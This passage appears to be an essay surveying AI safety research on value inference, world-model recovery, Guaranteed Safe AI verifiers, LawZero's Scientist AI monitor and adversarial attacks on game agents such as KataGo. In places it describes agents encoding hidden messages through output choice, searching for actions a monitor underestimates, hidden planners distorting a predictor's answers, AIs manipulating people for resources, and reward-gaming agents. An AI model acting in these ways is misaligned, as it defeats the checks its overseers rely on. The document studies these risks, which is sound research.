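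The weak point is the assumption about what the robot minimises. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer without that assumption. Their agent is a human whose preferences an AI is trying to learn, but the mathematics applies to any agent. They generously assume that the observer has a correct world model and knows the agent's entire policy, meaning what it would do in every state.

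They treat the agent as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, and p is a planner that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner covers all of the agent's skill, bias and error. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if

p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. They prove it with a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the given policy.

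Several explanations therefore fit a robot that takes route B. It may value fast, safe deliveries and plan competently. It may value nothing and have a planner that returns "route B" for any reward function. Or it may value delays and injuries and have a planner that always picks the option with the lowest reward. In general, if a planner p and a reward function R fit the policy, then so do −p and −R, where −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. Watching the robot in more buildings would not rule out these explanations.

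Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that an observer can't rule out the silly explanations by preferring the simplest one. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any compatible pair contains enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The silly pairs come close to that minimum, because a program can build each of them from the policy with a few extra lines. The pair with both signs reversed is about as simple as the original.

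A sensible account of a person, on the other hand, is probably more complicated. It would have to specify every bias, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The paper presents this last step as a conjecture, supported by an informal argument. The formal results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest.

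An observer in this position knows the agent's whole policy, so they can predict everything it does in the environment they have modelled. But they don't know what the agent is trying to achieve, which matters when they want to change something, such as using the same planner in a new building or building a second robot to help the first. Drawing on an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function that fits the evidence makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible case.

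In their view, people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, because they often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a minimal set would let an observer infer the rest from enough data. They point to a method that first supposes the agent is roughly rational, with random errors, and then adjusts the planner to fit the agent's behavior. They also warn that a wrong model of someone's reward function can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

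Engineers can read a robot's planner, but not a person's. If the delivery robot's planner is a few lines of code that minimise time plus w times the chance of injury, then the bounds of 1,579 and 5,000 are sound, and engineers can rule out the possibility that the robot has a hidden goal of causing injuries. The theorem is a much bigger problem for agents with learned planners or policies.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

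Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can set a sufficiently capable agent's goals and observe its policy can recover a model of its environment.

Their agent accepts goals as inputs. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and its rules must not change.

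The method is to offer the agent either-or goals and see which option it goes for. Roughly, a tester might ask a robot to make an attempt 100 times and let it aim either for at most 10 successes or for more than 10, with a different first move for each. A competent robot picks the option that is more likely to come true. By moving the dividing line and noting where the robot switches, the tester can estimate the chance of success on a single attempt. If P is the true probability of some transition, the error in the estimate is at most

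√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error bound for a transition with probability 0.5 is about 0.075. For one with probability 0.02, like the robot's chance of injuring someone on route A, it is about 0.021, so the tester can't rule out a chance of zero. Reducing that error to 0.002 would require goals with about 10,000 steps. Richens and colleagues note that agents can do well without learning rare transitions, and many accidents are rare transitions.

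In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and five actions, the average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This happened even though every agent violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely on some goals. The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, which can be optimal without their policies containing any information about the environment's probabilities.

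Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two older kinds of inference. Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a world model and a policy to find a goal. Their own method uses a policy and a goal to find a world model. Each method needs two of the three to find the third, so someone who can read only an agent's world model lacks the second input needed to infer its goal or policy in these ways.

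Even an inspector who also has the policy is worse placed to find an agent's values than Richens and colleagues' tester is to find its world model. The tester chooses the agent's goals, and can try as many as they like while the environment stays the same. The tester also assumes that the agent is good at achieving those goals, so its choices are evidence about what really happens. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can't set the agent's values or assume that it is good at satisfying them. Values are so hard to find in their theorem because it assumes nothing about the planner. An observer who could assume that the agent was optimal, and could watch it in enough different environments, could recover its reward function, apart from harmless differences of scale.

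The recovery theorem also weakens the idea that an accurate world model is a sign of a safe agent. Two agents that were equally good at following goals in the same building would yield nearly the same model, whatever their owners used them for. The theorem shows that a policy encodes a model of the environment, but Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show the agent plans with that model. They are more interested in how people could benefit from extracting a model from an opaque agent and using it to check plans in environments they don't understand well.

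### Whether the model's format matters

Byrnes makes a stronger claim than the argument above needs. He thinks that whether an AI is aligned has very little to do with the low-level structure of its world model, such as whether it stores knowledge as links in a graph. The distinctions he considers important are between advising a person and manipulating them, and between finding an ingenious solution and cheating the reward. He suggests assuming that the world model is a Bayes net, a graph of variables with probabilities attached, and expects this assumption to imply almost nothing about alignment.

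The failure that worries him most can happen without any part malfunctioning. The world model predicts, the planner plans, and the value function assigns values, but the agent carries out a plan to wipe out humanity because it has come to treat something in its world model as desirable when it shouldn't have.

A researcher who disagreed with him replied that engineers who knew how a system stored its concepts could work out the smallest set a task requires and withhold the rest. A system that didn't need human psychology for its task would then be unable to use it in planning. The engineers could also limit how deeply the system searches, and would understand the effect of that limit much better than the effect of limiting a neural network's computing time.

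Byrnes doubted both proposals. An AI that tries to design a better solar cell has a reason to manipulate people, since people control the money and laboratories. An algorithm that can learn about cars by watching a street will learn about pedestrians the same way. Nobody knows how deep a search has to go before it finds dangerous plans, and a dangerous plan might be shorter than the intended one.

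His objections are convincing for a general system that learns its own concepts, but much less so for a machine with one job. The delivery robot's graph has no variable for what people believe, so a planner that uses only the graph can't choose a route in order to mislead someone. But if the robot uses a trained policy with a camera, and people shorten its trip by stepping aside whenever it lurches toward them, training could reinforce the lurch. This could happen without the robot having any concept of fear, and the graph would not change.

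## The case for checking an opaque agent against a legible model

People may be able to block an agent's dangerous actions even if they can't read its values or infer them from its behaviour. On the third view, people keep the legible world model outside the agent and use it to check the agent's proposed actions.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of approaches that work this way. In each, a verifier uses a world model to predict the effects of an AI system, or of one of its outputs, and checks them against a safety specification. This gives the system a quantitative safety guarantee, which may be a proof that it never violates the specification, an upper limit on the probability that it does, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more reliable with more computation.

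The definition puts no conditions on how engineers build or train the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the guarantee holds "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable".

### Why the model has to be legible

A verifier can check some properties, such as a cap on the robot's speed, without a world model, because speed is one of the robot's outputs. Injuries also depend on who is in the corridor and how they move, so to check a limit on injuries, the verifier needs a model that predicts them from the robot's commands. People have to be able to trust that model, so Dalrymple and colleagues want it to be interpretable if possible.

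They also suspect that a good model is often easier to make legible than a good policy. The rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well, and the axioms of Euclidean geometry are much easier to write down than a program that proves theorems from them. They regard this as an empirical question, and the answer could differ between domains. Their examples favour the claim, since people invented the rules of chess. Nobody wrote the rules for how visitors move around a hospital, and a policy of stopping whenever someone comes close may be simpler than an accurate model of the visitors.

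The paper sorts world models into six levels, according to how much safety each approach would provide if it worked:

- **Level 0:** There is no explicit world model, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the system's design.
- **Level 1:** The world model is a trained black-box simulator.
- **Level 2:** A machine-learned system generates causal models. People test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have proposed, for instance in the scientific literature.
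- **Level 3:** The world model consists of one or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full. Machine learning may have helped to produce them.
- **Level 4:** Someone has formally verified that the world model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.
- **Level 5:** There is no world model, because the specification covers every possible world.

The delivery robot's graph would reach Level 3 once experts had checked every arrow and number in it. This would take an afternoon for a graph with two corridors, but would be much harder for a model with thousands of entities. Engineers can also mix levels within one system, for example by using a stricter model for the robot's sensors than for the people around it.

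Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and consider only the top three levels strong enough. At Level 8, the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it hasn't yet covered. At Level 9, it produces a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues don't insist on Level 10, which also requires a proof short enough for people to read. A program of a few hundred lines can check a formal proof, so people need to understand only that program to trust the proof. People therefore need to read the model and the specification, but not the agent or the proof.

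### The robot under a verifier

Suppose the hospital sets a limit of 0.005 on the chance of injury per trip. Before each trip, the robot's opaque network proposes a route and the verifier compares the graph's figure with the limit. The verifier rejects Route A, which has a 0.02 chance of injury, and accepts Route B, which has a 0.001 chance.

The result is the same whether the robot would give up 1,000 seconds to avoid an injury or 3,000, repeats yesterday's route, or has a hidden goal of injuring people. If the graph is correct, an inspector can say that 10,000 trips will cause at most 50 injuries on average, without knowing anything about the network.

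The inspector still can't say which route the robot will take if several are acceptable, and route C, through the loading bay, would also pass. The robot might also keep proposing route A and never deliver anything, so the engineers need a fallback, such as sending it along route B. Stopping is not always a safe fallback. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody should simply disable the controller of a self-driving car in use, and they call for a backup system that can bring such a machine to a safe state.

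The graph's figures are also based on a certain speed. If the network can change the robot's speed along the way, either the verifier has to check the speed too or the engineers have to cap it.

Somebody also has to choose the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave this to collective deliberation, because the specification encodes society's judgements about acceptable risk. The hospital might prefer a limit per year to one per trip, since a robot whose every trip carried exactly the permitted risk would have a 63 percent chance of injuring someone within 200 trips.

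An opaque agent might also send hidden messages through its choice among acceptable outputs. Nora Ammann, another of the paper's co-authors, discusses this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) and suggests requiring a proof that the agent's solution is the only acceptable one. The agent could then only give that answer or decline. For example, the robot could encode a message in its choices between routes B and C, but if the specification also required the fastest acceptable route, only route C would pass.

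### Errors in the model

The uncorrected graph put the chance of injury on route A at 0.005 instead of 0.02. Using that graph, the verifier would have accepted route A with a valid proof, but the robot would have injured people at four times the permitted rate.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The system then meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

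(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this is about 0.37. A robot that makes one decision per second takes 1,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. To guarantee 0.99 over the same period, the engineers would need an ε of about 0.00001. The formula gives a lower limit, which is all the engineers can guarantee, though the robot might do much better because many wrong predictions hurt nobody.

It is also hard to estimate ε. Engineers might compare the model's predictions with logged trips, but an agent that searches for good plans may end up in situations unlike those in the log.

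One remedy is to make the model vaguer. Ammann argues that a model can support a guarantee without being exact, as long as its claims are true, and calls such a model a sound overapproximation. Suppose the engineers replace the robot's single figures with ranges: 0.001 to 0.03 for route A, and 0.0005 to 0.004 for route B. The verifier uses the top of each range, so it still rejects route A and accepts route B. But if the engineers were less certain and raised the top of route B's range to 0.006, the verifier would reject that route too, making the robot less useful even though the guarantee would be more trustworthy.

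Engineers can also verify the system for a short period at a time and monitor it in between. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and hands control to a backup system if the two diverge. In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier looks a couple of steps ahead and confirms that a simpler, more cautious controller could still recover from the state the advanced one would leave the system in, so it doesn't have to show that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely.

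### Modelling people

People are probably the hardest part of the corridor to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and they note that such a model would itself be an AGI. They propose using nondeterminism instead. The model lists things a person might do, without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to confirm that the specification holds for all of them.

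Suppose people in the corridor walk in any direction at up to two metres per second. The robot travels at one metre per second and can stop in half a second. While it brakes, it moves another 0.25 metres and a person moves up to one metre. If it starts braking whenever someone comes within 1.25 metres, it will have stopped by the time anyone can reach it, and we can prove this without a theory of what people want or notice.

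However, the engineers have to decide which behaviours to include. If someone runs at five metres per second, the robot needs 2.75 metres to be sure of stopping in time. If the engineers leave runners out, the guarantee doesn't apply when someone runs, but including them may mean the robot hardly moves in a busy corridor. Nondeterminism works best when a machine can be cautious about everything a person might do and still do its job. Ammann accepts that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

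### Harms missing from the specification

A verifier checks only what the specification covers. If the robot has learned to lurch at people to clear its path, the verifier will accept the lurching as long as the chance of injury stays within the limit. The graph has no variable for fear, so the engineers would have to add one before they could write a rule against frightening people.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. This helps with harms that somebody has thought of, but if the specification omits a harm, the model can omit it too and still satisfy the requirement.

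A verifier needs a precise definition of harm, so a specification that says only "cause no harm" is not enough. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the person who receives it. Engineers can substitute something measurable, but the agent may learn to get around it, as with the bump sensor. They could also learn the specification from data about people's preferences, but this involves the same ambiguity as inferring values from behaviour, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the result is typically not interpretable.

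A compromise is to write the specification in logic and let neural networks define some of its terms. The hospital might forbid the robot to come within a metre of a distressed person, with a network classifying people as distressed or not. Anyone could read that rule without being able to find out what "distressed" means in it. The specification would have the same weakness as an agent with named concepts and unreadable values.

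Some specifications are easier to write for a whole machine than for its parts. Engineers can define a collision, even though nobody can fully define what it means for a car's camera network to recognise a pedestrian correctly. Ammann similarly hopes to avoid defining everything people value by specifying which states a system must stay out of in a particular setting.

### Dickson's critique

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that this approach will soon provide strong guarantees against the most serious threats. Formal verification deduces guarantees from completely specified rules. Dickson argues that this works for software and mathematics because people can write down all the rules, which they can't do for the physical world.

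Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a tool called PropCheck to make sure that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't cause a failure, but they didn't prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk, so perfect software would still leave the other 80 percent. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal verification, but they don't prove that their cars won't crash.

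Dickson then considers the 2024 paper's example of an AI that verifies whether a DNA sequence is safe to manufacture. He argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus affects people is to simulate it inside a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its starting state. Researchers at Google needed several years and 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain.

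Ammann replies that a guarantee doesn't need such a precise prediction. To show that a virus can't infect people, someone could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and confirm that no pair would let the virus in. Because the model is conservative, this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. She concedes that even this check is beyond current capabilities. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the biology that such proposals require to a thousand years of progress.

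Steve Omohundro, another co-author, offers a more modest version in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would list the approved sequences, and the verifier would ensure that the machine makes only those. He denies that he and his colleagues ever proposed automatically judging which sequences are safe. But the 2024 paper does include an AI that verifies the risk of any given sequence, so Dickson was criticising something in the paper. Omohundro's version is much more practical because it needs almost no model of biology. The board's experts, rather than a proof, would determine whether a sequence is dangerous.

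Dickson also says most advocates believe they can guarantee a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe objected that a specification can allow some probability of harm, as the robot's limit of 0.005 does. The objection is fair, but the verifier still needs trustworthy figures to compare with the limit.

Dickson also objects that a buyer who has checked a proof about a DNA synthesiser doesn't know that the synthesiser on the bench matches the one in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet is in an even worse position. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods for tying a proof to a particular system, but acknowledges that these depend on hardware that nobody has tampered with.

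She recommends the approach for systems that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, and not for chatbots, which narrows the dispute considerably. One commenter, who had turned down co-authorship of the 2024 paper, complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, and about dangerous near-future AI when they argue that the approach is important. The same person called the proposal "vaporware" and thought monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. The objection to monitoring is weak, because a guarantee holds only relative to a model and a monitor can reveal that the model is wrong. The complaint about scope is stronger. Someone else replied that the paper was less than a year old and that several funded projects would test its ideas.

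### The cost of proof and the Safeguarded AI programme

Even with a good model and specification, proofs have traditionally taken a lot of specialised labour. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to train AI systems to do most of this work. They also argue that the expense would fall over time, because engineers could reuse specifications and verification methods for new AI systems, whereas they have to repeat thorough tests for each one. In early 2025, Ammann cited AI systems whose success rate on a set of formal mathematics problems had risen from 26 to 63 percent in a year.

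Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but expects much less help with models and specifications, which he considers the harder part. He thinks major help with these would require an AI well beyond human ability and would come too late to protect anyone. Ammann hopes that narrower AI assistants could suggest parts of a model and produce counterexamples that reveal its gaps, while human experts audit the result.

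The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directs. One part of the programme develops tools for mathematical assurance, including a language for writing world models that can express several kinds of uncertainty. Another part was meant to fund machine-learning teams to build specialised AI systems that could use those tools.

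In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning work shortly before applications closed. General-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive anyway. He had come to think it more likely than not that the programme would select none of the applicants.

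The programme put its effort into the toolkit instead, and expanded its focus from controlling physical systems to also cover software, hardware, multi-agent systems and more informal knowledge. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from cyberattacks. ARIA planned to release the toolkit as open source so that AI companies could train their models on its problems. A small trusted program would check each proof. Dalrymple expects this check to be much harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

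The pivot supports Ammann's expectation that AI would make proofs easier to produce, but it doesn't show that AI can produce good models of the physical world. A firewall mostly needs a model of software and of what an attacker might send, and Dickson already accepts that formal verification works for that kind of problem. ARIA gave other reasons for the pivot, mainly that AI was advancing quickly and that information technology gives faster feedback. Still, a successful firewall wouldn't show whether anyone can verify a robot in a corridor full of people.

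### A predictor with no goals

A learned world model could cover far more of the world than experts could write down, but people would have to trust its answers. Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the 2024 paper, is scientific director of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build a model people can trust, called Scientist AI. It is meant to understand the world without pursuing goals of its own, so that people can use it to judge the actions of agents they don't trust.

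In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a system with two main components. The generator proposes hypotheses, including claims about what causes what, and has to state them in a form people can inspect. The paper calls these statements "interpretable fragments of a world model". The estimator is a neural network that assigns probabilities to statements. The generator doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the estimator assesses everything it proposes.

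Suppose someone asks whether route A will lead to an injury this afternoon. The generator might suggest that a change of shift will crowd the corridor. If the estimator gives this a probability of 0.7, and gives injury a probability of 0.026 if the corridor is crowded and 0.006 if it isn't, the answer is

0.7 × 0.026 + 0.3 × 0.006 = 0.02

A person can read the hypothesis and check the arithmetic. They can't see how the network arrived at 0.7, 0.026 or 0.006.

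LawZero tries to keep goals out of the estimator in two ways. First, it rewrites the estimator's training data so that most claims become records of who made them. For example, the false claim that the Sun goes around the Earth becomes the true statement that Ptolemy wrote that it does. The estimator has to explain why people say things, and infer what is true from the pattern in what they say. Fornasiere and colleagues hope this will stop it from imitating the goals and deceptions found in human writing.

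The second is a property of the training called consequence invariance. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match to make his prediction come true. To avoid giving the estimator a similar incentive, LawZero plans to train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its predictions. People can still ask it what would happen if it gave a particular answer.

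Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define the property formally. Let σ be any rearrangement of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ and every question about y given x,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

For example, if a fair coin toss will decide which of two identical robots gets a repair tomorrow, the predictor must give both robots the same chance, because there is no evidence for favouring either one. Bengio and colleagues offer this as a specification, not a practical test, because suitable rearrangements are hard to find in a realistic world.

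The estimator compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm, with and without an action. The system blocks the action if it raises the log-odds by more than a threshold α. Suppose the chance of injury is 0.0001 if the delivery robot stays put. The increase is then about 5.3 for route A and 2.3 for route B, so a threshold of 3 would block route A and allow route B. This rule limits how much an action multiplies the odds of harm. If the chance of injury from staying put were only one in a million, the increase for route B would be 6.9, and the system would block route B too.

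### The 2026 safety case

A predictor could undermine this arrangement by giving low estimates for dangerous actions. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if a specified kind of harm would remain too likely even with the guardrail in place. They prove that, under certain conditions, the probability of ending up with such a predictor at any point in training is at most

C × R

When all possible predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

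The important question is whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that require the predictor to make many coordinated errors, or very large ones. If a harmful plan depended on 20 false answers, and a random predictor had an independent one-in-ten chance of giving each, the probability that it would give all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. But a neural network produces all its answers with the same weights, so a single flaw might cause many errors at once.

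They expect C to be small because of consequence invariance, which means that training does not reward a predictor for causing harm or for any other effect on the world. Training could therefore favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but such accidents are hard to rule out by argument. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. The paper lists what the procedure for rewriting the training data must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm.

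The proof also measures danger relative to an ideal reasoner with the same data as the predictor. If the data contain nothing about fire drills, the ideal reasoner may underestimate the risk of a fire drill in corridor B, and so may an honest predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude such mistakes from their safety case, along with deliberate misuse, adversarial questions and the safety of agents that others build on the predictor.

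These exclusions matter because LawZero hopes to use Scientist AI to monitor other companies' most advanced systems and block their harmful actions. An agent supervised this way might search for actions whose danger the estimator underestimates, which would amount to asking it adversarial questions. The safety case addresses whether the estimator has hidden goals, but it doesn't show that the estimator could withstand a capable agent trying to get past it.

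### An estimator that nobody can read

The obvious objection to Scientist AI is that its estimator is as opaque as the value functions and policies it is supposed to evaluate. The estimator might contain knowledge that its answers don't reflect. Ruthenis hoped a readable world model would solve this problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the generator's statements have to contribute to the prediction. Training penalises the estimator if its probabilities for a chain of statements are inconsistent, so it can't easily attach a plausible explanation to a false conclusion. In the corridor example, the estimator could not bring route A's chance of injury below the limit of 0.005 just by predicting an empty corridor, because the chance of injury in an empty corridor is already 0.006. It would also have to misstate the injury figures, which someone could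 check against accident records.

This makes the estimator easier to question, but only when it uses the generator. When it answers directly, there is no explanation to examine. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem, since the network could hold beliefs that it can't express in words. In principle, it could even contain a hidden planner that distorts the most important answers while keeping its explanations coherent. They argue that such a planner would have to produce a sustained pattern of errors, which their proof shows is unlikely. That argument depends on C and R being small rather than on anyone being able to read the model.

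## Poor or unexplained decisions from agents with correct models

People have less need for a verifier if agents with correct, readable models seldom make bad decisions. Much of the evidence on this comes from games, because researchers know a game's true rules and can check whether an agent's model of it is correct. Some of the agents studied work from a correct list of objects but have a learned policy. Others look ahead using exact rules but judge positions with a learned value function. A few systems have no learned parts at all, and their choices can still be hard to explain.

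### Watching the wrong paddle

In the video game Pong, two players slide paddles up and down to hit a ball past each other. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents called SCoBots to play Pong and eight other Atari games. A SCoBot first lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position and size. It then uses fixed formulas to calculate relations between them, such as vertical distance. A decision tree uses these relations to pick an action. Delfosse and colleagues first trained a small neural network to pick actions, then copied it into the tree.

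The object lists came from the game's memory, so they were almost perfect. A SCoBot has only the part of a structured world model that describes the present, and nothing in it predicts the next state.

The Pong agent beat its computer opponent by 17.2 points on average, compared with 14.6 for a human player. But when Delfosse and colleagues read the path through the tree for one moment of play, they found that the agent's choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. They also discovered that the game makes the opponent follow the ball up and down with a small delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 0.996, so an agent that lines up with the opponent will usually meet the ball.

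The object list couldn't have revealed this, since it gave both positions correctly and an agent could use either one. A causal graph of the game would have helped a little more, because it would contain an arrow from the ball to the opponent's paddle, and a careful reader might have guessed that an agent could use the paddle as a stand-in for the ball. But the graph would be the same for an agent that watched the ball.

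Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect a neural agent's choice, were misleading. For agents trained on Pong, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agents played for the right reasons.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent's paddle invisible while it went on playing. SCoBots and ordinary neural agents both dropped to about the level of random play. An agent trained without the opponent on its object list won by 17.5 points in the ordinary game and could still play when the opponent was invisible. The difference between 17.2 and 17.5 is well within the noise, so nobody could have told from ordinary scores which agent was watching the ball.

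The delivery robot could fail in the same way. Suppose the corridor lights come on whenever somebody walks in, and the robot's trained policy slows down for lights instead of for people. Its graph correctly shows that people set off the lights, and the robot drives safely as long as the lights work. When they fail, it drives past people at full speed, even though its world model contains everyone's correct position.

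Agents failed at another of the games, Kangaroo, for a different reason. The player is a mother kangaroo whose task is to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Agents usually learned to stay there and punch. They pursued the stated objective well, but it was a poor description of the task. An inspector with a correct model of the game and its scoring could have predicted this before training by comparing the points from the two plans. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress toward the joey, the agent completed the level.

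### Easier games and lower scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested many more agents by making their games easier. They edited the games' memory to change one thing at a time and left the agents unchanged. About 130 people also practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and later played an altered version. People did better on the altered version in 13 of 15 games, including the four below. The scores are for agents trained from pixels with two standard methods, PPO and IMPALA.

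| Game and change | PPO: original, altered | IMPALA: original, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18, −15 | 9, 6 |
| Freeway (a chicken crosses a road): all cars stop | 31, 8 | 33, 35 |
| Boxing: the player's character turns red | 99, −1 | 94, −3 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525, 0 | 6,244, 0 |

The Kangaroo scores fit what Delfosse and colleagues had found. With no monkeys in the game, the agents scored nothing even though the way to the joey was clear, as would be expected if they had learned only to punch monkeys.

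Agents with object lists also did worse on most altered games. Colour changes barely affected them, but most did badly when the gameplay changed. SCoBots lost the least, about 20 percent overall. The IMPALA agents had no object list and still averaged above the level of human experts on the altered games, though they lost more than half their score on 10 of the 15 games in the human study. Blüml and colleagues conclude that explicit objects help but aren't enough.

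The object lists were still correct after the change to Pong, and they still included the ball's position. The objection that no agent has a correct model of a newly altered game is fair for a model that predicts how the opponent will move, but not for these lists.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is a program that plays Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. It plays far better than any human. Its world model is the rules of the game, which are exact and which a beginner can learn quickly. Like AlphaZero, it uses these rules to search ahead before each move, guided by a policy network and a value network trained on games KataGo played against itself.

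In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't use its weights. Their attacker played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with an early, weak version and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies.

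The attacker first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 of its games against this version.

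When trained again, the attacker found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games to this attack. With 4,096 search steps per move, which should make it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3 percent of games. It lost 82 percent with a million steps and 72 percent with ten million.

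Giving KataGo 2,400 times as much search raised its share of wins against the attacker from under 3 percent to 28 percent. The 28 percent figure comes from only 50 games at ten million search steps per move, so KataGo's true share could be anywhere from about 16 to 42 percent. Searching that much takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

In games that KataGo goes on to lose, its value network typically puts its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Search corrects the mistake only if it goes deep enough to reach the capture.

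The attacker is otherwise a weak player, and amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time. People can therefore understand the failure quite well, even though they can't read the network that causes it. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differ by one stone, which completes a ring in one position and is missing from the ring in the other. The activity was fairly similar at layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26. This suggests where the fault is, but doesn't show what the network is computing there.

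Reading KataGo's world model could not have exposed this weakness, because the rules of Go are the same whether or not a player understands rings. Professionals and enthusiasts had practised with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. Their attack showed that KataGo makes blunders a human would avoid. Confirming that an agent makes no such blunders is much harder, because another attacker might still find one.

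### Defences that failed

KataGo's developer began training it on positions with rings in December 2022, and the original attack soon stopped working. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against the defended programs. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues. Its rows differ in amount of search and attacker training time, so they don't show a trend.

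| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no training on rings | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023, some training on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more training on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more still | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

For the last row, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo learned to beat each attacker it had met, but not new ones. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing used to train the defended program, won 81 percent of games when KataGo used 512 search steps. It also attacked a ring, but one with a slightly different shape. To a human, these rings differ subtly and call for nearly the same defence.

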